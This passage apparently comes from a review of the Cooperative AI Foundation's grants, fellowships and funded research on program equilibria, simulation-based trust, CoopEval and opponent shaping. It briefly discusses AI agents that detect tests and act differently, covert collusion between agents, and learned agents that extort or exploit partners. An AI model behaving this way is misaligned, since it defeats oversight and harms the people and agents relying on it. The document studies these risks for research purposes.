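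Four of the 35 papers won best-paper awards. They covered inferring rewards in cooperative games, passing knowledge across generations, controlling large groups of cooperating agents, and teams playing against an adversary. In three of the four, the agents that have to cooperate are on the same side, a setting the foundation rated low by 2025.

Titles are a rough guide, and the reviewers may have rejected papers on commitment or verification. A workshop at NeurIPS was also likely to attract people who trained agents, because many cryptographers and economists who study these problems publish outside machine-learning conferences. The organisers came from the same community, and four of the five who ran the 2021 workshop are on the foundation's list of advisers.

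The 2021 workshop also had a mentorship programme for researchers in the first three years of a doctorate. Each was to work with a senior researcher, who would comment on their methods and paper.

### Seminars, summer schools and partner programmes

The foundation used its early online seminars mainly to collect arguments about what it should fund. Its summer schools had a more direct role in recruitment. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli, then the foundation's associate director for research and grants, wrote that 74% of attendees at the second summer school, in 2024, said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. The figure is encouraging but weak evidence, because attendees were already interested enough to come and their motivation may fade.

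The 2025 summer school, in the English town of Marlow, had over 65 participants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025). The 2026 school, in Toronto, had 45. The foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes talks on bargaining, law, evaluating language models and helping groups with conflicting preferences find common ground. Lewis Hammond, the research director, recommended work on multi-agent evaluations, on detecting and preventing collusion, and on "agentic inequality".

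The participants' own work came closer to the three aims. The best project prize went to a proposal on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave no player worse off. The team asked whether changing what two bargaining agents know could produce such an improvement. Team member Nathaniel Sauerberg was also a runner-up for best poster, with work on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Honourable mentions went to posters on AI representatives that deliberate for people and on why reputation systems may fail for agents built on language models. The best poster award, however, went to work on multi-agent learning.

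The foundation also recruited through other organisations. It paid for a cooperative AI track in the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The track had room for up to six fellows in 2025, and PIBBSS offered $300 for each referral that led to a fellow. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, one fellow studied how norms of cooperation evolve among language-model agents. The foundation spent $34,147 on two scholars at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. One measured the power that language-model agents acquire, and the other tested how well language models judge their own knowledge and that of others. None of the three projects was about commitment, verification or mediation.

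### The doctoral fellows

The Cooperative AI Foundation offered its first doctoral fellowships for 2025, with up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition where necessary. It would renew the funding for up to three years as long as the student continued to work on cooperative AI, even if the project changed. For 2026, all fellows received money for conferences, computing and other support, but only "Scholars", those ranked in the top 1% of applicants, could also receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses.

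The foundation chose 16 fellows for 2025 and 14 for 2026. Tilli put the number of first-year applications at 150, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) gives 177. The second figure is probably right, because the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that the 240 applications for 2026 were an increase of 35%, which fits 177 but not 150. The success rate therefore fell from about 9% to about 6%.

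Staff and outside experts judged the 2025 applications in two stages. In both years, the criteria were the potential impact of the research, academic excellence and a clear interest in problems of cooperation. The criteria did not favour any particular area, so the fellows' interests should be a somewhat better guide than the research grants to what able young researchers wanted to work on.

The table groups the fellows by the main subject of the profiles they wrote for the announcements. Many profiles describe a career more than a project, and several fellows could reasonably go in another row.

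| Main subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | 0 |
| Verification between parties | 0 | 0 |
| Mediation, broadly understood | 1 | 5 |
| Multi-agent learning and teamwork | 5 | 3 |
| Game theory, with no particular device | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluation, security and oversight of groups of agents | 2 | 4 |
| Alignment, AI assistants and other topics | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **14** |

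Sauerberg is the only fellow counted under commitment, because of the poster on verifiable commitments. His profile mentions only game theory and how AI systems might play games differently from humans. Another fellow lists "verification strategies" among his interests, but he seems to mean methods for checking a model's own reasoning, which do not help one party check another.

The increase in mediation is the clearest change between the two years. The six fellows in that row study subjects such as deliberation, consensus and AI systems that help people cooperate. Probably fewer than six study mediators in the strict sense. In 2026, the foundation also chose at least two fellows to study covert coordination between AI agents and ways to detect it. The table counts such work under oversight.

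Many of the fellows already had links with the foundation's grantees. Nine of the 30 named a grantee as their supervisor or adviser, including two of Conitzer's students and two of Foerster's. Zora Che, one of the MATS scholars, became a 2025 fellow. Another 2025 fellow, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at the foundation, and the foundation did not explain in its announcement how it handled that application. Some overlap is to be expected when a funder builds a small field, but it also means the choice of early grantees affected who was in a position to apply later.

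### Supply of proposals or the funder's preference

One explanation for any shortage of grants on the three aims is that few researchers proposed such work. The unspent money in 2024 supports this to some extent. Even if both pending projects had gone ahead, the Cooperative AI Foundation would have had at least £490,000 left, enough for about three more grants at the median size it reported, close to £150,000. A good proposal on commitment would not have had to displace another project, so either nobody submitted a proposal on that subject or the reviewers did not think any were good enough.

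The papers accepted at the two workshops fit this pattern, since the organisers invited work on commitment but accepted very little. Mediation had a different sort of shortage, because people were interested in the area but many applicants proposed something slightly outside it. The Cooperative AI Foundation said that its area on AI for human cooperation attracted many out-of-scope applications, and reminded applicants that the AI system must directly address the parties' partly conflicting interests.

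To tell whether the foundation preferred some topics or simply received more proposals on them, however, we would need to know how many proposals on each topic it received and how many it funded. Suppose it received 40 eligible proposals on multi-agent learning and 10 on commitment. If it funded a tenth of each, it would make four grants for learning and one for commitment without preferring either. If it had instead received 25 on each topic, the same grants would mean that a learning proposal was four times as likely to be funded. The foundation's review of 2024 gives no such breakdown, so we cannot tell from the final list of grants whether it preferred some topics.

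The supply of proposals explains least about what the foundation funded before 2024, when it chose grantees without an open competition. Later, the foundation itself affected which proposals it received. It says it did little outreach in 2024, and the wording of that year's call gave specialists in commitment, verification or mediation little reason to think it was meant for them.

The foundation could also increase the supply of researchers, though slowly. Before presenting his work on verifiable commitments in 2026, Sauerberg had been a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a visiting scholar at Conitzer's laboratory, which had received the foundation's first major grant.

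## The game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

Conitzer moved from Duke University to Carnegie Mellon to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a $500,000 grant to the lab for 2021 to 2025, which tied with a grant at Stanford as the largest on the foundation's December 2024 list.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* confirms the other gift, $3 million from the foundation's own donor. Only the $500,000, one seventh of the combined total, counts as the foundation's spending. The laboratory would probably have written many of the same papers without it.

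The foundation said its grant was meant to build the decision theory and game theory that advanced machine agents need to cooperate. It did not mention commitment or verification, but much of the laboratory's theory is about one or the other.

### Why software agents need a different game theory

Game theorists have usually had human players in mind, or firms and states run by humans. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld set out a research agenda for game theory in which the players are software. They thank the foundation and its donor, by then called Polaris Ventures, for support.

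They begin by warning that making each agent want nearly the right thing is not enough. In their example, two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels. People want it to be as good as possible, and so do the agents, except that each gets a small bonus for choosing the lower level. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2. This is a version of the traveller's dilemma, a standard game in economics.

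Software agents have ways to avoid failures of cooperation that people rarely have. One agent may be able to read another's source code, or run a copy of it to see what it will do. Two agents may also be copies of the same program, in which case it is odd to assume, as game theorists normally do, that they choose independently.

The agenda also covers disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options. Each step must be verifiable, and the players must order the steps so that nobody gains by stopping halfway. Conitzer had worked on this with Yuan Deng in 2017 and 2018, before the grant. They found that deciding whether a good outcome is reachable is computationally hard in general, but that cooperation is always attainable if players can rule out randomised strategies. AI agents might disarm by committing, line by line, to code that prevents certain behaviour.

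### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the data-sharing game described earlier, two firms get 3 each for exchanging good data and 1 each for exchanging junk. If one firm sends junk and the other sends good data, the firm that sent junk gets 5 and the other gets 0. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, so a single extra space in one firm's program makes both defect.

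A more flexible program would run the other firm's program and copy its move. But if both firms submit such a program, each starts by running the other and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies that program's move.

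Suppose both firms submit it. Firm A's program runs firm B's, which runs firm A's again, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of stopping and cooperating, so the chain ends after 100 runs on average. Each earlier program then copies that cooperative move, and both firms get 3.

If firm B instead submits a program that always sends junk, firm A's program sends good data only 1% of the time, so firm B averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. A program that sends junk half the time averages about 2.27. No mixture of junk and good data reaches 3, so the two FairBots are in equilibrium.

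FairBot responds to what its partner's program does, regardless of how that program is written. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study the broader family FairBot belongs to, programs that work by running their opponents. They consider these programs relatively robust because opponents that act the same receive the same treatment.

None of this guarantees a fair outcome. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games. Roughly, programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the data-sharing game that minimum is 1, so programs can sustain an arrangement in which one firm always sends good data and the other does so half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. If the first firm refuses, the other firm's program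 sends it junk, and the first firm gets 1. Program equilibrium is therefore dual-use in the foundation's sense, because the same transparency can support a fair agreement or a lopsided one.

### Paying to simulate the other player

It is a strong assumption that both players can read each other's code. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse a case in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so incurs a deduction from that player's payoff.

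In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If Bobble's AI cooperates, they make $50,000 and split it. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and walks away, so neither earns anything. Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to test the AI in a sandbox, at a cost of $7,000. She learns exactly what it will do and hires it only if it will cooperate.

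The new equilibrium is not one of perfect honesty. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then have a reason to cheat. So both randomise:

- Bobble cheats with probability 7%. Blind trust then earns Alice 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. Testing earns her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is the same amount.
- Alice tests five times out of six. A cheating Bobble gets $150,000 in the remaining sixth of cases, or $25,000 on average, exactly what it gets by cooperating.

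Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, compared with what they would get if Alice walked away. The paper proves that simulation creates equilibria that are better for both players in any trust game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, provided no payoffs happen to tie.

If the price of a test halves to $3,500, Alice still tests five times out of six, because her rate of testing depends on Bobble's temptation to cheat and not on the price. Bobble's rate of cheating, however, halves to 3.5%. This is useful to funders of verification, since it implies that a cheaper check can improve behaviour even if nobody uses it more often. On these figures, testing stops being worthwhile to Alice once a test costs $20,000.

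The theorem has demanding assumptions. The simulation must reveal the AI's actual move, Alice must always make her own best response to what she learns, and the AI must be unable to tell that it is in a test, or unable to act on that knowledge. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Conitzer and Oesterheld mention in a related discussion, shows what can happen when the last assumption fails. The cars' software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI agent that cannot tell a test from the real thing has a reason to behave well in both, but philosophers dispute how it should estimate the chance that it is in a simulation.

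Even when the assumptions hold, the bad outcome remains possible. Bobble may cheat most of the time and Alice may walk away without testing, and neither can improve on this alone. And outside trust games, simulation can hurt the player who uses it. The paper gives a two-player example with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

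Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player picks Down and gets 2. If the row player always simulates first, the column player can submit an agent that plays Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The column player's payoff then rises from 1 to 2 and the row player's falls from 2 to 1, because simulation has made the column player's commitment credible. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which simulation makes both players worse off, because their cooperation depends on one of them keeping something private.

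### Cooperation between similar agents

Simulation still requires access to the other agent. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that much less information can be enough for cooperation. Its five authors include Conitzer and Jakob Foerster, whose Oxford laboratory received the foundation's other early grant.

In their model, each player submits a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two players' policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the difference is below some threshold and defects otherwise. A player can exploit such a policy only by submitting a different one, and the difference makes the exploited policy less cooperative too.

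Suppose both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects alone gets 4. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players set their threshold at 1, both always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 3/4, it defects half the time, but the other player defects a quarter of the time. The first player's average falls from 3 to 2.75, so it has no reason to change.

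This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector in the data-sharing game got 5 instead of 4, the same change would raise its average from 3 to 3.125, and the same measure of similarity would not sustain full cooperation.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, there is a way of measuring difference that makes the outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be a simple yes or no. In the proof, it reports a match if both players submitted exactly the prescribed policies, and each policy punishes the other player when there is no match. A single trustworthy number can therefore support the same outcomes as full access to source code, but somebody has to design the measure and both players have to believe it.

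A second theorem in the same paper is more relevant to the foundation's wish for differential progress. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to the other's payoff. The similarity measure must also meet a few intuitive conditions, such as scoring copies as at least as similar as any other pair. The best equilibrium is then unique and gives both players the same payoff, so similarity can rule out the unequal outcomes that program equilibrium allows. But the theorem does not cover the data-sharing game, because good data from a partner is worth 3 to an honest firm and 4 to one that cheats.

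Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than the theorems suggest. Randomly initialized policies trained against each other generally learned to defect. Policies reached partial cooperation only when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models. They told each model that it and its partner were, for example, 80% similar, then had it play a prisoner's dilemma once instead of submitting a policy. Conitzer is a co-author, and he and two other members of the laboratory thank the foundation for financial support.

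Whether similarity should matter here is controversial. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice, and its choice has no effect on a partner that is deciding separately. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should also consider what its choice indicates about its partner's. If two near-copies usually choose alike, one that cooperates has good reason to expect the other to cooperate.

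Kundu and colleagues turn the second view into an equilibrium concept. An agent that considers abandoning a shared strategy assumes that its partner will do the same with probability *b*. In the data-sharing game, a firm that abandons cooperation then expects 5 − 4*b*, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating once *b* reaches 1/2. A check that catches cheating with probability *q* gives the same formula, with *q* in place of *b*. But unlike a check, which works on any agent that cares about its payoff, similarity works only on agents that reason in the evidential way. Some games also have no equilibrium of this kind for intermediate values of *b*.

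Six of the nine models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% (seven times in ten) and never at 100%. Each score comes from only ten samples, so small differences between models mean little.

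More worryingly, some models cooperated even when the similarity score was meaningless. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, two of which compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to high scores even from those two tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that these scores were meaningless, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models also tended to judge themselves very similar to others after reading the others' explanations. On a test of expert knowledge, where models' answers often differed, scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation, but the models' own judgements of similarity led to a good deal of it. A dishonest agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

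### CoopEval

The theorems about programs, simulation and similarity show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not whether real AI agents will reach it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do so under several older ways of supporting cooperation.

CoopEval is clearly linked to the laboratory. Emanuel Tewolde is a doctoral student of Conitzer's and a member of FOCAL, and Conitzer co-supervised the paper. Both thank the foundation, its donor and a fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn for support, and Tewolde also holds one of the foundation's doctoral fellowships. But the acknowledgements do not mention the laboratory's grant, which was due to end in 2025, and three of the five authors worked at Zhijing Jin's laboratory in Toronto, which had several funders, including the foundation. The foundation therefore helped fund CoopEval, but its $500,000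 grant covered at most part of the work.

The main results cover four games. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma. In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The last is a public goods game, in which three players can each contribute to a common pot or free-ride. The team added one of four mechanisms to each game:

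- **Repetition**: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation**: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation**: players can delegate their move to a mediator with a public rule.
- **Contracts**: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

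For the last two, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner.

The payoffs in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma show why these mechanisms should work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. With repetition, a player can expect five rounds in total, worth 10 if both cooperate throughout. Defecting from the first round against a partner that never forgives is worth 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Under a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner, the defector is left with 1 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does, which even a good mediator does not achieve.

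Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version. If every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, that players see the fuller record. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium as long as everyone ignores the mediator or rejects the contract.

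The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. It told each model to maximise its own points. The models played in every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
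|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the better performers. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappears. With a mechanism, the models that use it badly disappear instead, and cooperation becomes almost universal. This suggests that competition between selfish agents need not destroy cooperation if the rules are right.

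The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The margins reported for contracts, mediation and repetition overlap or nearly do, as do those for the two kinds of reputation. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post for the foundation, Tewolde calls the results a starting point and not a verdict. He writes that they compare particular implementations, and that reputation may have done badly because the models had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting one another's records. He also suggests that models find contracts easier to use because the changed incentives are explicit.

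Like any measure of total welfare, the averages also don't show which models gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

### From the theorems to deployed agents

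Of the three aims, FOCAL's work contributes most to commitment. A program that others can read is a conditional commitment, and the laboratory has helped explain which such commitments are stable, how they can hold despite differences in code, and when similarity favours equal payoffs. CoopEval also tests mediators and contracts directly. The foundation's first major grant therefore supported work on commitment, whether or not the foundation neglected that aim elsewhere.

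The work contributes less to verification. Kovařík and colleagues explain how useful a check is and how the resources it requires affect behaviour, which could help someone decide whether to build one. But the models generally assume that a reliable check exists. In a program game, the code each player submits is by definition the code that plays. A real company could publish FairBot and run a different program. Its partner would need proof that the published program is making the decision, which program equilibrium does not provide.

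Language models make the problem harder because their behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, which companies often keep secret, as well as on private instructions and whatever the agent finds while it works. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out that full transparency is rare, and that it would require at least one model to take in another at least as large as itself. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose models such as neural networks in this way. Simulation works without understanding the code but can require a lot of computation. FairBot's 100 runs per decision are manageable for a short program, but much less so for an agent that spends an hour on each task. Raising its chance of unconditional cooperation to 10% would cut the average to 10 runs, but a partner that always cheats would then get 1.4 instead of 1.04.

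CoopEval avoids these difficulties by having the experimenters run the mechanism. The mediator always follows its published rule, payments go through, and records of past behaviour are accurate. Outside the experiment, somebody has to establish what each agent did before a contract can pay out, and an agent with a bad reputation may try to return under a new name. Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards" that would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its guarantees and its known failures. Kundu and colleagues caution against using unverifiable similarity signals in deployed systems.

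## Grants for multi-agent learning

Four of the foundation's grants went to researchers who study what happens when several agents learn at once. The theorists at Carnegie Mellon mostly studied agents that can read, simulate or compare one another. Few AI agents have that kind of access to one another, but many learn from experience.

| Recipient | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | Learning that takes account of other agents' learning |
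| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Opponent shaping in more complex games |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | How cooperation arises in large groups of learners |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners |

The four grants total about $560,000 at typical exchange rates. All four count here as general multi-agent learning because, based on the Cooperative AI Foundation's descriptions, none aimed mainly to find a way to bind agents, check on them or mediate between them.

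The Oxford and London grants both supported work on opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to influence what its partner learns. The Oxford grant was broader because Foerster's new laboratory also planned to study how AI systems adapt to human strategies and norms.

### How one learner shapes another

An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Let θ1 be the first agent's parameters, θ2 its partner's, and V1(θ1, θ2) the first agent's expected reward when the two interact. An ordinary or "naive" learner repeatedly makes small changes to θ1 that would raise V1 if θ2 stayed the same, even though the partner is also learning and so changing θ2.

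*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, which earlier sections mentioned as a way for learners to reach tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent with policy parameters θ1 maximises V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its expected reward after its partner, with parameters θ2, takes its next learning step. That step is Δθ2 = η∇V2(θ1, θ2), where ∇V2 is the change in θ2 that raises the partner's expected reward fastest and η sets the step size. Because V2 also depends on θ1, the LOLA agent can change what its partner learns by changing its own behaviour.

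For example, suppose the data-sharing game is repeated many times. Firm A's agent sends good data with probability *a* if firm B's agent sent good data in the previous round, and with probability *b* if firm B's agent sent junk. Firm B's agent sends good data with probability *x*, regardless of what happened before. All three probabilities start at 1/2.

1. Firm A's agent treats good data and junk alike, so firm B's agent gains nothing by sending good data. Its average payoff falls at a rate of 1.5 as *x* rises, and it learns to send more junk.
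2. If firm A's agent is a naive learner, it finds that its own payoff falls at a rate of 0.75 as either *a* or *b* rises. It lowers both, and the two agents drift towards mutual defection.
3. If firm A's agent is a shaper, it also considers firm B's next learning step. A rise in *x* would benefit firm A at a rate of 3.5. Raising *a* makes good data more rewarding for firm B (by 3 per unit), and raising *b* makes it less rewarding (by 4 per unit).
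4. With η = 0.1, shaping therefore adds 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = 1.05 to the case for raising *a*, and subtracts 0.1 × 3.5 × 4 = 1.4 from the case for raising *b*. The totals are +0.30 for *a* and −2.15 for *b*.

The shaper learns to play tit-for-tat, answering good data with good data and junk with junk, only because this increases its own payoff. If its estimate of its partner's learning rate η were below about 0.07, the benefit would be too small and it would lower *a* instead.

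Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection, while LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of 50 training runs, compared with about 21% for naive learners. When LOLA agents estimated the effects of changes to their strategies from play instead of calculating them exactly, their average fell to −1.17.

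LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, even when the partner is also using LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return. This can lead to very low scores in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, but if both go straight, each gets −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this version.

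### Whole episodes as moves in a larger game

The result for chicken comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), by Lu, Willi and two colleagues, all at Oxford. They acknowledge that the foundation sponsored one of them, Schroeder de Witt. Their method, M-FOS, looks much further ahead than a single step and needs no formula for how the partner learns.

M-FOS treats each episode, a complete run of the underlying game, as one move in a larger game. The two agents play an episode, and then the partner updates its policy in its usual way. The shaper looks at what happened and chooses its own policy for the next episode. After 100 episodes in the small games, the researchers use its total reward to improve the way it chooses policies. A shaper trained like this can give up reward in the third episode if that makes its partner more profitable by the fiftieth. (In the small games, it could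 see the partner's current policy, but not the rule by which the partner learned.)

In the same prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues report these average payoffs per round:

| Partner | M-FOS gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner was cooperative enough to exploit, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner adapted in steps too small to keep up, so it ended with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

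The researchers tested whether slow learning was the whole explanation by letting another partner see M-FOS's next policy and work out a near-perfect response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against this partner. It had learned a form of extortion that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, in which the victim's best response is to cooperate but the extorter gets most of the benefit.

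M-FOS's exploitation of LOLA is less certain than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each matchup. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, the researchers first trained each against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because simply training two shapers together tends to be unstable.

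### Khan's test in larger games

Khan's grant, the smallest of the four, led to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023). The paper replaced the two-part design of M-FOS with one neural network, called Shaper, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. Its acknowledgements list the foundation's grant along with support from a British research council and others.

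In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper was even more exploitative than M-FOS, averaging −0.1 per round and leaving a naive learner with −2.8. But both agents did well in a grid-based version of the game from Melting Pot, a suite of tests for multi-agent learning. In this version, agents collect tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and its naive partner 21.49, while two naive learners earned 5.56 each.

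Shaper had the same selfish objective in both games. In the grid version, it picked up most of the tokens at the start, especially those for defection, which left its partner with cooperative ones. The partner then learned that it benefited from using them. The structure of the game therefore determined whether shaping helped or harmed the partner, so it is hard to tell from tests on a few games whether a shaping method is safe.

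Khan and colleagues also had shapers that were trained against naive learners play each other. Two copies of Shaper earned about 16.5 each, but when Shaper played M-FOS, they earned 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, not much different from two naive learners. Agents from different developers may well meet in this way, so good results between copies of one method are weak evidence about how a mixed population would perform.

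The team also found a fault in Coin Game, a popular test that both earlier studies had used. Two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses two points when its partner takes a coin of its colour. A good test of reciprocity should require an agent to remember what its partner did, but in Coin Game an agent can often infer this from the positions of the agents and coins. A method with no memory did about as well as Shaper. Some shapers also took all the coins before the partner could learn anything. Success in Coin Game is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to reciprocate over long sequences of actions.

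### Shaping language-model agents

These experiments used small, specialised networks. More recent work has extended shaping to language models, though on a modest scale. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One agent, the shaper, received a running tally of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Its partner learned after each 20-round episode, while the shaper learned only after five episodes.

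In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each scored 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper scored 3.96 and its partner scored 0.10. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly reduced its own cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier play did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from more than extra information.

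Shaping helped both sides in the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting a hare alone is safer. Pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged a payoff of 1.30. With a shaper, both agents learned to hunt stags and got 3.96 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with each other only when the shaper's payoffs were changed to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

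Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that they used one small model and that the agents could choose between only two moves and could not talk. Their results apply to partners that keep training on their interactions. Many deployed models don't, although the researchers expect some will.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary training, in which each model learns from its own reward, also made several open language models greedy in three social dilemmas. To counter this, the paper uses Advantage Alignment, a newer shaping method that avoids LOLA's more difficult calculations. The method starts from an action's "advantage", meaning how much better the action turns out than the agent's usual behaviour. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a study of investment policy, explains that the agent adds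 a second term to its own advantage. For two agents, this term is the partner's advantage multiplied by a weighted sum of the agent's own past advantages.

Suppose an action leaves the agent 0.5 worse off and its partner 1 better off, and the second term has a weight of 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent learns to take it more often. If they add up to −2, the score is −1.5 and the agent learns to avoid the action. The agent therefore becomes more generous the better the interaction has gone for it.

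### Cooperation or exploitation

Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation recognised early on that opponent shaping was dual-use. On 29 October 2022, the foundation published *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a blog article by one of the developers of M-FOS. The developer acknowledged that M-FOS tends to exploit weaker partners, and that it shaped them into full cooperation only when the researchers rewarded it for all players' average payoff.

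A developer could reward a shaper in this way, but a selfish developer has little reason to. The change can also backfire. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered giving their shaper the sum of both payoffs and found that, in equilibrium, the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

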